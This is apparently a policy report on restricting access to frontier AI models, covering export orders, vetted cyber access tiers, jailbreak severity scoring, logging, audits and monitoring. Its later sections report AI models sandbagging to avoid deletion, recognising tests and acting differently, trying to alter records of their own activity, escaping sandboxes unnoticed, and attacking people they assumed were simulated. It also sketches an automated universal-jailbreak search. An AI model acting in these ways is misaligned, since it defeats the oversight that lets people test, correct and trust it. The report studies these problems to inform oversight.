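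Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek a temporary block while the case continued. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding its authority under the 2018 Act, the emergency powers law and the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute from which Congress largely exempts BIS. The argument that access is not an export was more promising because it concerned the limits of the government's power.

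Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case once foreign users had access again, so the court never ruled on the order. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

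Lutnick lifted the licence requirement citing BIS's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, Fox Business reported. He did not concede that he had lacked the power to impose it, and he kept the option of restoring it. Judges normally dismiss a case once the government withdraws the disputed order, but they can make an exception if officials are likely to repeat an action that ends too quickly for a court to review. An 18-day suspension might qualify, but a company would have to keep paying for litigation after its service was restored to find out. An AI developer would also risk its relationship with the officials who could suspend its next model.

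## Can providers limit a model to approved users?

If Congress or a court decides that remote use of a model counts as an export, the provider will still have to work out which of its users are foreign. Anthropic could not do that in June 2026, so an order about foreigners cut off Americans too. AI companies have since built detailed systems for limiting their riskiest models to vetted customers, but they have no reliable way to sort the users of a mass-market model by nationality.

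### How access tiers work

Like their predecessors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, differ only in their safeguards. If a Fable user asks for code that exploits a software flaw, the safeguards should block the request. A Mythos customer may get the code, depending on its access tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains how a customer qualifies:

1. An organisation gives its legal name, address and business registration number, and describes its security work. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.
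2. Anthropic checks these details and, for the higher tiers, looks for evidence of the applicant's expertise.
3. The applicant accepts terms that ban extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, among other things.
4. On most business accounts, an administrator then turns on access for particular staff or projects.
5. Anthropic normally keeps records of what they do, and can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation.

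The programme has three tiers.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Authorised simulated attacks on power grids, flight systems and similar targets |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
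| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |
| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |

The evidence for the Red Team tier is fairly hard to fake. For example, a testing firm can show a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws or a recognised accreditation. Anthropic prefers records it can look up independently and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile. A genuine firm could still employ a dishonest tester, so the firm must also confirm that it runs background checks.

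Vetting an applicant doesn't help if a hacker later steals the account. Anthropic therefore makes members replace their API keys, the codes that identify their software, at least every seven days. From 15 December it will stop accepting long-lived keys even in the lowest tier. OpenAI has required individual members of its programme to use hardware security keys since 1 September.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a lower access tier, Daybreak Blue, that removes the outside filters from its general-purpose models, and a higher tier, Daybreak Red, with models trained specially for security work. In OpenAI's test of advanced hacking requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the filters on and 2.0% in Daybreak Blue, while the specially trained GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%.

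Almost all of Sol's refusals in that test therefore came from its training, not the filters. OpenAI has to train an extra model for its top tier, but it can withdraw that model without affecting the one the public uses. A government could also issue an order that covers only the security model.

### Who has been admitted

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 partners, including Apple, Cisco and Amazon's cloud business. On 2 June it announced about 150 more, after several weeks of work with its partners, open-source developers and the US government. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new group covered more than 15 countries, and for most partners the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report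 cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

The Commerce Department took over choosing the approved users ten days later. Lutnick's letter of 26 June referred to the organisations on its list of approved Mythos 5 users as "certain trusted partners", according to Reddie. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic's announcement called them "a set of US organizations" and did not name them.

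The list also let the approved organisations' foreign employees use the model, so Anthropic now only had to check which organisation an account belonged to, which it already knew. Officials had apparently decided that working for a trusted organisation was a good enough safeguard.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program. Glasswing's members were to move into the Specialized tier, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). OpenAI similarly released GPT-6 Cyber in November to a small number of approved customers at first, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026).

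A newer, smaller scheme covers biology. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, that lets vetted researchers use Mythos for work that Fable's biology safeguards block. The program had enrolled its first participants by September, and by late November researchers could apply. Approval covers only one field, so a verified security tester still faces the normal biology safeguards.

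| Programme | Who decides | Number admitted | US government's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April to October | Anthropic | About 200 selected by June | Worked with Anthropic on the June expansion |
| Mythos 5 list of 26 June | Commerce Department | More than 100 | Chose or approved the organisations |
| Defense and Red Team tiers | Anthropic | Not stated | None stated |
| Specialized tier | Anthropic | "A small group" | Helps to review every application |
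| OpenAI's Daybreak | OpenAI | Not stated | None stated |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Anthropic | "First participants" | Helped to develop it and enrol participants |

### Why nationality is hard to check

A provider can estimate a user's location from their IP address in milliseconds, although users can disguise the address. Checking a user's identity with a document and a selfie takes a few minutes. Neither check shows whether the user is American. A French tourist may be using the service from New York, and a Canadian student in Boston may have a Massachusetts driving licence.

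Anthropic accepts a driving licence as proof of identity, but an ordinary licence does not prove citizenship. A US passport does, though only about half of Americans have a valid one. A foreign passport isn't enough to rule someone out, because export law treats permanent residents of the United States much like citizens. The provider would have to ask many users for immigration papers and learn to spot forgeries.

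Employers have far more information about their workers than an AI company does, and some have still been wrong about their workers' nationality. In 2025 a US court sentenced an Arizona woman who had helped North Koreans get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies under stolen American identities. If one of those companies had told its AI provider that all its staff were American, it would have been wrong without knowing it.

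Company accounts make the problem worse because the provider often deals only with the company, not the person typing. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the June order, warns that checking logins is not enough. A sales system or an automated agent may send requests for a foreign employee or contractor who has no account. Some systems also switch to the newest model automatically, so a customer could start using a restricted model without deciding to.

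Asking the employer to check users also creates legal risks. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a US Justice Department case over its export compliance checks, which had required permanent residents to show a foreign passport before they could start work. An employer that sorts its staff by nationality to keep an AI account could make a similar mistake.

Resale also makes it harder to check who uses a model. Suppose an American software firm builds a help desk on a model's API and sells it to 500 businesses, which together have 200,000 customers in 40 countries. The AI company sees only one American account. It can require the software firm to check its customers, as the proposed rules for cloud hosts would have done, but the firm would then depend on those 500 businesses to check theirs.

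AI companies have partly avoided this problem by limiting what the end user receives. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a security product can run Mythos in the background and give its user only a suggested patch or an alert. The user cannot ask for an attack. Members of the verification programme need separate approval for each service they offer customers, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. In a similar scheme at OpenAI, a partner's staff operate the model and customers, the company says, "receive the outcome".

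Selling products that report flaws in the code customers submit is probably safer than giving customers the model, and it makes their nationality matter less. But a report about a flaw in a widely used program would also help a criminal attack other people running it, so the products still need checks on whose code a customer submits.

A provider can build nationality limits into a service if it plans for them. On 30 November Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that verified public-sector teams could use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, a separate set of Amazon data centres that US citizens operate. Customers there can use it on work covered by the US arms export rules, which restrict what foreigners may see. Amazon screens the holder of the main account, but the customer controls who else can log in. This arrangement works much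 better for a defence agency than for a chatbot with customers in almost every country.

### Screening 100 million users

Suppose a hosted model has 100 million users, of whom 70 million are foreign nationals. An order requires the provider to exclude them all, and it has a nationality check that gives the right answer 99% of the time for both groups. (The numbers are illustrative, and no current check is known to be this accurate.)

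| | Check excludes | Check admits |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million foreign nationals | 69.3 million | 700,000 |
| 30 million Americans | 300,000 | 29.7 million |

The provider would wrongly admit 700,000 foreigners and wrongly exclude 300,000 Americans. About 2.3% of the remaining users would be foreign. The check would have to be 99.999% accurate to reduce the number of foreigners admitted to 700.

Whether 99% is good enough depends on the purpose of the order. Blocking 99% of foreign users would end nearly all the provider's foreign business, which might satisfy a government that wanted to pressure another country. But Lutnick's letter required a licence for every foreign user, and US export law allows civil penalties even for unintentional violations. A provider that relied on this check would have 700,000 possible violations, so its lawyers might well advise it to shut the model down for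 everyone.

The average also doesn't show who gets through. A tourist who fails the check will probably give up, but a foreign intelligence service can try again with better documents, and it may need only one account. The provider could make the check stricter, for example by accepting only US passports, but that would turn away the millions of Americans who don't have one.

Vetting works much better on a small scale. If 1,000 organisations apply for a restricted tier and ten are fronts for criminals, a check that is 99% accurate will on average admit 0.1 of the ten fronts and wrongly reject about ten of the 990 legitimate applicants. Reviewers can also spend longer on each applicant. Reviewing all 1,000 at a full working day each would occupy four or five people for a year, while spending just one minute on each of 100 million users would occupy more than 900 people for a year.

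A provider can therefore carry out an emergency order within hours if the order closes a restricted tier or limits it to named organisations. An order to exclude foreigners from the public version will in practice suspend that version for everyone, unless officials give the provider months to prepare.

### Fraudulent accounts

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but in February 2026 it disclosed that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said they were collecting the answers to train their own models.

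That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach in a few weeks. Some accounts may have been very active, but the average may explain why it is hard to find such a campaign by looking at one account at a time. The 24,000 accounts are only those that Anthropic found and attributed to these companies. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it still described distillation as something developers often do on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts.

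These figures are strong evidence that ordinary sign-up and regional blocks do not keep out a well-funded organisation. They are much weaker evidence about the vetted programmes, where an impostor would have to invent a business with a public record in security. Stealing or borrowing a real member's access seems more likely, so the rules on login keys and the limits on the number of users matter.

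Providers can also make a fake account less useful without learning who owns it. Anthropic has put tighter technical limits on new API accounts to hinder distillation, and it announced that the limits would apply to every user of its future models. Such limits help against mass copying but would do little to stop a spy who needs only one good answer.

### Privacy

In *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), the French trade publication LeMagIT describes the Cyber Verification Program as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance of their work to get models without the usual filters. By default, Mythos customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A security tester's prompts may describe flaws that a client has not yet fixed, so those records would be very useful to a thief.

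Anthropic plans to store the data in the customer's own cloud, where software will look for misuse and the customer's staff will normally do any human review. This protects the customer's secrets but relies on an organisation to investigate its own employees. Until the system is ready, some customers with an existing exemption can use Mythos without any stored records. If someone stole an account from one of these customers, however large or careful the customer, Anthropic would have less evidence of what the thief had done.

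Collecting identity documents creates a different risk, which is that they could be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained about 70,000 users' ID photos from a company that handled its customer support. An AI company that checked 100 million people would hold a far larger collection, or pay a contractor to hold it. Identity checks would also end anonymous use for people with good reasons for it, such as a journalist in a country that punishes critics. These drawbacks seem reasonable for a few thousand security professionals who want a model that can write attacks, but they are much harder to justify for everyone who uses a model for ordinary tasks such as editing a spreadsheet.

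### Small defenders and foreign allies

Organisations inside these programmes have gained a lot. Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026, according to Claims Journal. Outsiders benefit when a partner fixes a program they also use, but nobody has checked the software that outsiders wrote themselves. In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, about a thousand times as many as Glasswing had let in.

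Since the October changes, a volunteer who maintains an open-source program can apply for the Defense tier with an ordinary paid subscription and should hear back in two days. But a freelance tester cannot join the Red Team tier, however skilled. A small firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent work. These rules exclude honest new companies along with newly created fake ones.

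Money is another barrier, and the AI companies have offered to pay some of the cost. OpenAI promised cyber defenders $1 billion in credits, according to *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Anthropic (2026) offers open-source projects free scans by its strongest models. The scans may be more useful to volunteers than credits, since volunteers do not have to qualify for anything or learn a new tool.

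Better safeguards on the public version would help the most people. Fable has been allowed to look for software flaws since September, though not to write exploits for them, so a hospital's programmer can do much of this work without joining a restricted-access programme. Each task a provider can safely move to the public tier reduces the harm of being excluded from the restricted tier.

Foreign organisations have had less certain access than American ones. The June order came ten days after Anthropic announced partners in more than 15 countries, and any of those partners that had moved to Mythos 5 lost access to it. Only US organisations regained access under the list of 26 June. US organisations also got Mythos 5.1 first, in September, while Anthropic worked with the government on admitting others.

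This is a poor result even if only American interests count. Banks, airlines and telephone networks in allied countries connect to American ones and often run the same software, so an attacker can enter through whichever is weakest. The current rules seem more open. Anthropic accepts national identity cards, which the United States does not issue, and a British accreditation for security testers. Applicants may show a passport, but the published rules do not require proof of US citizenship. However, the government helps to review every application for the highest tier, and the rules do not guarantee that an ally will keep its access if relations with the United States get worse.

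### Favouritism

Several of Glasswing's first partners, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, already had close business ties to Anthropic. CrowdStrike, another founding partner, competes with security companies that had to wait for access to Mythos. Early access could help such a company find flaws in its own products and improve what it sells.

These companies write or protect software that much of the world uses, so a programme with room for 50 members that aimed to protect as many people as possible would probably have included most of them even without a commercial motive. Nobody has shown that Anthropic rejected a better candidate for commercial reasons. But Reddie warns that AI companies are becoming "de facto gatekeepers" for strategically important technology, with commercial incentives that may not match the public interest.

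The problem would remain if officials made the choice. Lutnick's list had no published criteria, and he could change it at any time. A company that had criticised the administration could not tell whether officials had left it off for security reasons. In the Specialized tier, both the provider and officials can reject an applicant, who may not learn which of them objected.

The lower tiers show how to reduce the suspicion. Anthropic publishes the evidence it wants, so a rejected testing firm can check its application against the list and reapply after seven days. Anthropic could also publish the number of applicants and approvals by country and type of organisation, which would reveal little to an attacker. For the top tier, the government could publish the grounds on which it may object and let applicants request a review by someone who wasn't involved in the original decision. The top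 tier is also the only one without a deadline for decisions, and adding one would help applicants such as a power company that needs to test its control systems before an attacker does.

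## Can officials judge a model's risk from tests, logs and audits?

Before officials limit a model to certain users, or take it away from everyone, they need to know what it can do and how well its safeguards work. They can learn this from tests, records of how people use it, and outside audits. These methods are fairly good at showing that a model can do something dangerous, but much worse at showing that it won't.

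### The disputed evidence of June 2026

The evidence about the Fable 5 jailbreak came from several organisations, and much of it is still unpublished. Amazon's report described software flaws the model had found and one exploit it had written. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the administration called the source a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic stressed that the jailbreak was narrow. Both could be right, since a reliable source can report a minor problem.

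Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the report with Amazon and the government. It gave the same tasks to weaker models and says several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed none of the hacking abilities that set Mythos apart.

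| Finding | Who produced it | Who else supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 identified flaws and wrote one exploit | Amazon | Anthropic, after reviewing the report |
| The models might reach foreign military intelligence | Commerce Department | No published evidence |
| Weaker models could do the same | Anthropic | The R Street Institute says the jailbreak also worked on GPT-5.5 |
| The old and new safeguards are extraordinarily strong | CAISI, the government's testing centre | Known only through Anthropic |
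| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic, working with the government | No published test data |

The comparison is good evidence that the exploit itself added little risk. It is weaker evidence about the flaws, because flaws are easier to find when the tester already knows where they are, and Anthropic does not explain in its post how much help the weaker models got. The comparison also covers only what Amazon reported. Officials may have worried about what the same prompts could find in other software, and checking that would have required a different test.

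A tester would need about 300 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A few dozen attempts would not be enough to support the 99% figure, and Anthropic did not publish how many were made. Even a 1% failure rate may be too high if attackers can keep trying. At that rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, although repeated attempts also make the account easier to notice. Anthropic says the few replies that get through may contain information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

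The new classifier had caused extra false alarms, but in September Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported fewer false alarms for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch. The company had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak in Fable 5.1.

But a good test result can quickly go out of date. CNAS reports that in January 2026 Anthropic's defences had withstood more than 1,700 hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak. The next month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced a more powerful way to search for one. The attacker adds random distortions to a batch of forbidden requests until some get past the safeguards, which provides a score to improve. The attacker then gradually removes the distortions while adjusting the attack text to keep the score high. In April AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. It also found a jailbreak for single exchanges with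 Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

### Scoring a jailbreak

The common scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic promised in June exists as a draft called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is supposed to be several times more serious than the last.

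Suppose a tester finds a prompt that makes a hosted model write a working attack on hospital software, using a flaw that no other tool can exploit. It took the tester months to find the prompt, and only the tester and the AI company know it. The draft scale has four parts:

| Part | What it measures | The hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools | 4, the maximum, because it would help even experts to do severe harm |
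| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | 0, because it works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the prompt into an attack | High, because the prompt works the first time |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get the prompt | 0, because it is hard to find and secret |

The company adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Its staff can raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it in this case, because a serious new flaw in widely used software can justify a response even if the jailbreak is narrow. If somebody posts the prompt online, the discoverability score goes from zero to the maximum, though the model has not changed. If a free model becomes able to write the same attack, the capability gain score drops to zero, the scoring stops, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

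Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used program. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw would have been serious in December 2021 but is CJS-0 today, because every scanner already detects it.

By the same rule, the Amazon jailbreak would probably be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. The scale therefore incorporates the argument Anthropic made during the dispute. That argument is sensible, but officials should be wary of letting a model's developer choose the comparison tools and run the tests.

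CNAS suggests a government process instead, in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on other companies' models and match the response to the risk. CNAS's scale also has four parts, but one of them is "depth", meaning whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. This is a useful addition because a jailbreak that fails after one answer is much less help to someone who wants the model to run an entire attack.

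### What companies log

Officials can use tests to learn what a model might do, but they need logs to see what people did with it. Fable 5 came with a 30-day storage rule that also covered business customers who could previously opt out. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that customers objected. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a plan to leave the records in customers' own clouds, which it intended to introduce in phases from autumn 2026.

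The EU has different rules for AI systems used in high-risk areas such as hiring and credit. These systems must automatically record events that help identify risks and monitor how the system works, but the rules do not generally require a copy of every conversation. The rules apply to a hiring tool, for example, rather than to the hosted model it may rely on, so an investigator might need records from two companies.

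A court can require much broader storage. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. News organisations were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of how the chatbot used their articles. The order covered most consumer accounts and business customers using the API without a zero-retention agreement.

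| | What the company keeps | For how long | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rule for Fable | Prompts and replies | 30 days by default | Automated systems, and staff in some cases |
| EU rules for high-risk systems, from 2027 | Automatic event logs | At least six months | The provider or the organisation using the system; regulators on request |
| The 2025 order to OpenAI | Chats, including ones users had deleted | New chats until 26 September 2025; those already saved for longer | A small legal and security team at OpenAI |

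Millions of ChatGPT users who had no part in the lawsuit lost control over their chats. Someone who had asked about an illness and then deleted the conversation could no longer count on it disappearing after 30 days. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. People who described their job, town and medical history may still be identifiable without their names. A government that requires AI companies to keep logs for safety should therefore also limit the use of those logs in unrelated cases.

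Logs can be very useful after an incident. When Anthropic investigated how Claude had broken into outside systems during hacking tests, it first searched stored transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. It then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by that search. According to Anthropic, the review found the four known incidents again and no others that were as serious or worse. No team of people could have read that many transcripts in a reasonable time, but the result depends on how well one Claude model can spot misconduct by another.

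Investigators also need to know that the logs are complete. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, notes that OpenAI reported its agents had tried to alter records of their own activity. The agents' written reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and the evaluator METR found no evidence that agents had successfully tampered with it. A company can reduce the risk of tampering by sending the logs to a separate system that the agent cannot edit.

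### Reporting incidents

Regulators cannot read every company's logs, so they rely partly on companies to report their own findings. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires such reports from anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, which applies to large developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Senate negotiators' draft would have Congress override both laws.

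| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Under SB 53, the company must also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice have between two and 15 days to report an incident, depending on the harm. They get two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights.

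Short reporting deadlines help only if the company notices the incident. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm, but Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

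Neither state's deadline would have made Anthropic find the tip sooner, because both run from when the company learns of an incident. SB 53 probably would not have required a report. Its definition of a critical incident includes deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. A false tip that hurts nobody is outside that definition, and the Hugging Face break-in probably is too.

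The delay also matters for logging, because if a customer's agent had sent the tip and Anthropic had looked for it two months later, the ordinary 30-day record would have been gone. Keeping everything for longer would help investigators but reduce everyone else's privacy. Companies could instead extend retention only for records of what agents do on outside websites, such as the forms they submit, and delete the rest of the conversation on schedule. They could also test their own detection by planting harmless fake incidents and measuring how long their staff take to find them. Regulators could ask for those results, which would be better evidence than a company's promise to report promptly.

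### What auditors can see

An auditor's conclusions depend on what the company lets them examine. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three kinds of access:

- With black-box access, the auditor sends prompts and reads the replies, as a customer does. This is enough to show that a jailbreak works.
- With white-box access, the auditor can also study the model's weights and internal calculations, or train it further to see what abilities its refusals hide.
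- With outside-the-box access, the auditor can read documents about the model's training, safeguards and earlier tests, and may interview staff.

An auditor checking whether Anthropic could have found the Philadelphia tip sooner would mainly need information about the company's procedures rather than access to the model. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and access to a model's source code, but American auditors get only what the company agrees to share.

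Audits also differ in how much assurance they provide. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels. At the lowest, auditors spend a limited time on particular systems and rely partly on what the company tells them. At the highest, they check continuously and use methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. The paper treats the lowest level as roughly the best current practice. The White House accord's signatories have promised to hire auditors by 31 December, and those auditors could work at any of these levels.

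An auditor may be less independent if the company it audits chooses and pays it, because it may worry about losing the next contract. But even an independent auditor may have little influence over what the company does with the findings. METR, an outside evaluator, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three, but Anthropic itself decided whether that was too fast. It concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its risk thresholds for autonomous AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disagreed, arguing that such judgements ultimately rest on "vibes". A regulator could avoid this kind of dispute by making companies state, before the test, what result would lead them to delay a release.

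A government laboratory has no clients to please, but it still needs access to models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). AISI had also paused its highest-risk hacking tests after agents acted against real people during one of them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that by 1 October the institute had tightened internet access, started monitoring tests in real time and changed how it designed them, and could resume most of its work. Officials cannot count on a laboratory being ready when they need a test result the same afternoon, as Lutnick did in June.

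### Models that recognise tests

On 2 December AISI published new evidence that oversight is getting harder. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

The model may consider the possibility that it is being tested and then carry on as normal, so the 96% figure does not show how often its behaviour changed. Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring that. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal state, and found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the size of the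 effect, or of whether it made the model's behaviour better or worse.

A model that believes it is being tested could behave better or worse than it otherwise would. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, edited a model's written reasoning to remove the idea that it was in a test. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13% to 24%, so the ordinary test had made the model look safer than it was. In AISI's July incident, by contrast, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and went on attacking them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's reasons for thinking so were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

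Some simple arithmetic shows how much this can weaken a test. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a new model is unsafe, and that a safe model passes their test 95% of the time. (These numbers are made up.)

| | Unsafe model doesn't recognise the test | Unsafe model recognises it and behaves well |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an unsafe model passes | 20% | 90% |
| Chance that the model is unsafe if it passes | 2.3% | 9.5% |
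| Chance that the model is unsafe if it fails | 64% | 18% |

If unsafe models can detect the test, a pass barely changes the officials' original estimate of 10%. A failure is less informative than before, but it still nearly doubles their estimate. This fits Järviniemi and colleagues' advice to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to treat the situation as unreal.

Tests of ability suffer less from this problem. If a model writes a working exploit in a test, it has that ability, whatever it believes about its situation. But a model could hide an ability by failing on purpose. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the policy institute IAPS, describes an experiment in which a model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

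A model may recognise a test without disclosing it in its output. IAPS reports that in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model identified them slightly less often and disclosed this in 11%. An auditor with only black-box access could therefore miss most cases of this, which is a strong reason to give auditors the internal tools that Anthropic used.

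Evaluators can also improve tests by building them from records of real work, so that the model has fewer clues that it is being tested, and by comparing its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release should no longer be the main form of control. It proposes relying more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them live, handling incidents well and regularly renewing their authorisation.

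Live monitoring also has weaknesses. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the public version may be worse at escaping.

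Monitors that read a model's reasoning have a related problem, because models need to write down less and less of it. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes. As models do more work without writing it down, they can also plan more without a monitor noticing.

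AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. In the sandbox tests, the monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Officials can therefore require stronger sandboxes, so that a model can escape only through complex actions that are easier to detect. They can check a sandbox before release without guessing what the model intends to do.

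## Do restrictions reduce risk or move it to other models?

Even if a test shows that a hosted model is dangerous, suspending it makes people safer only if attackers cannot easily switch to another model. Defenders also lose access to the model, so officials have to compare the attacks a restriction prevents with those that defenders would have stopped with the model.

Suppose in one month a hosted model would help attackers carry out 20 extra attacks and help defenders stop 10 others. The table uses these invented numbers to compare three outcomes of a suspension.

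| After the suspension | Attacks prevented | Attacks defenders fail to stop | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a substitute | 20 | 10 | 10 fewer attacks |
| Both sides replace 80% of the help they lost | 4 | 2 | 2 fewer attacks |
| Attackers replace 80%, defenders 30% | 4 | 7 | 3 more attacks |

A good substitute makes the suspension matter less to both attackers and defenders. In the last case, the suspension does harm because attackers switch more easily than defenders. This is plausible, since a criminal can download a Chinese model the same day, while a bank's security team may need weeks of approvals or be forbidden to use one.

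### How far open-weight models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's overall score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. Closed laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

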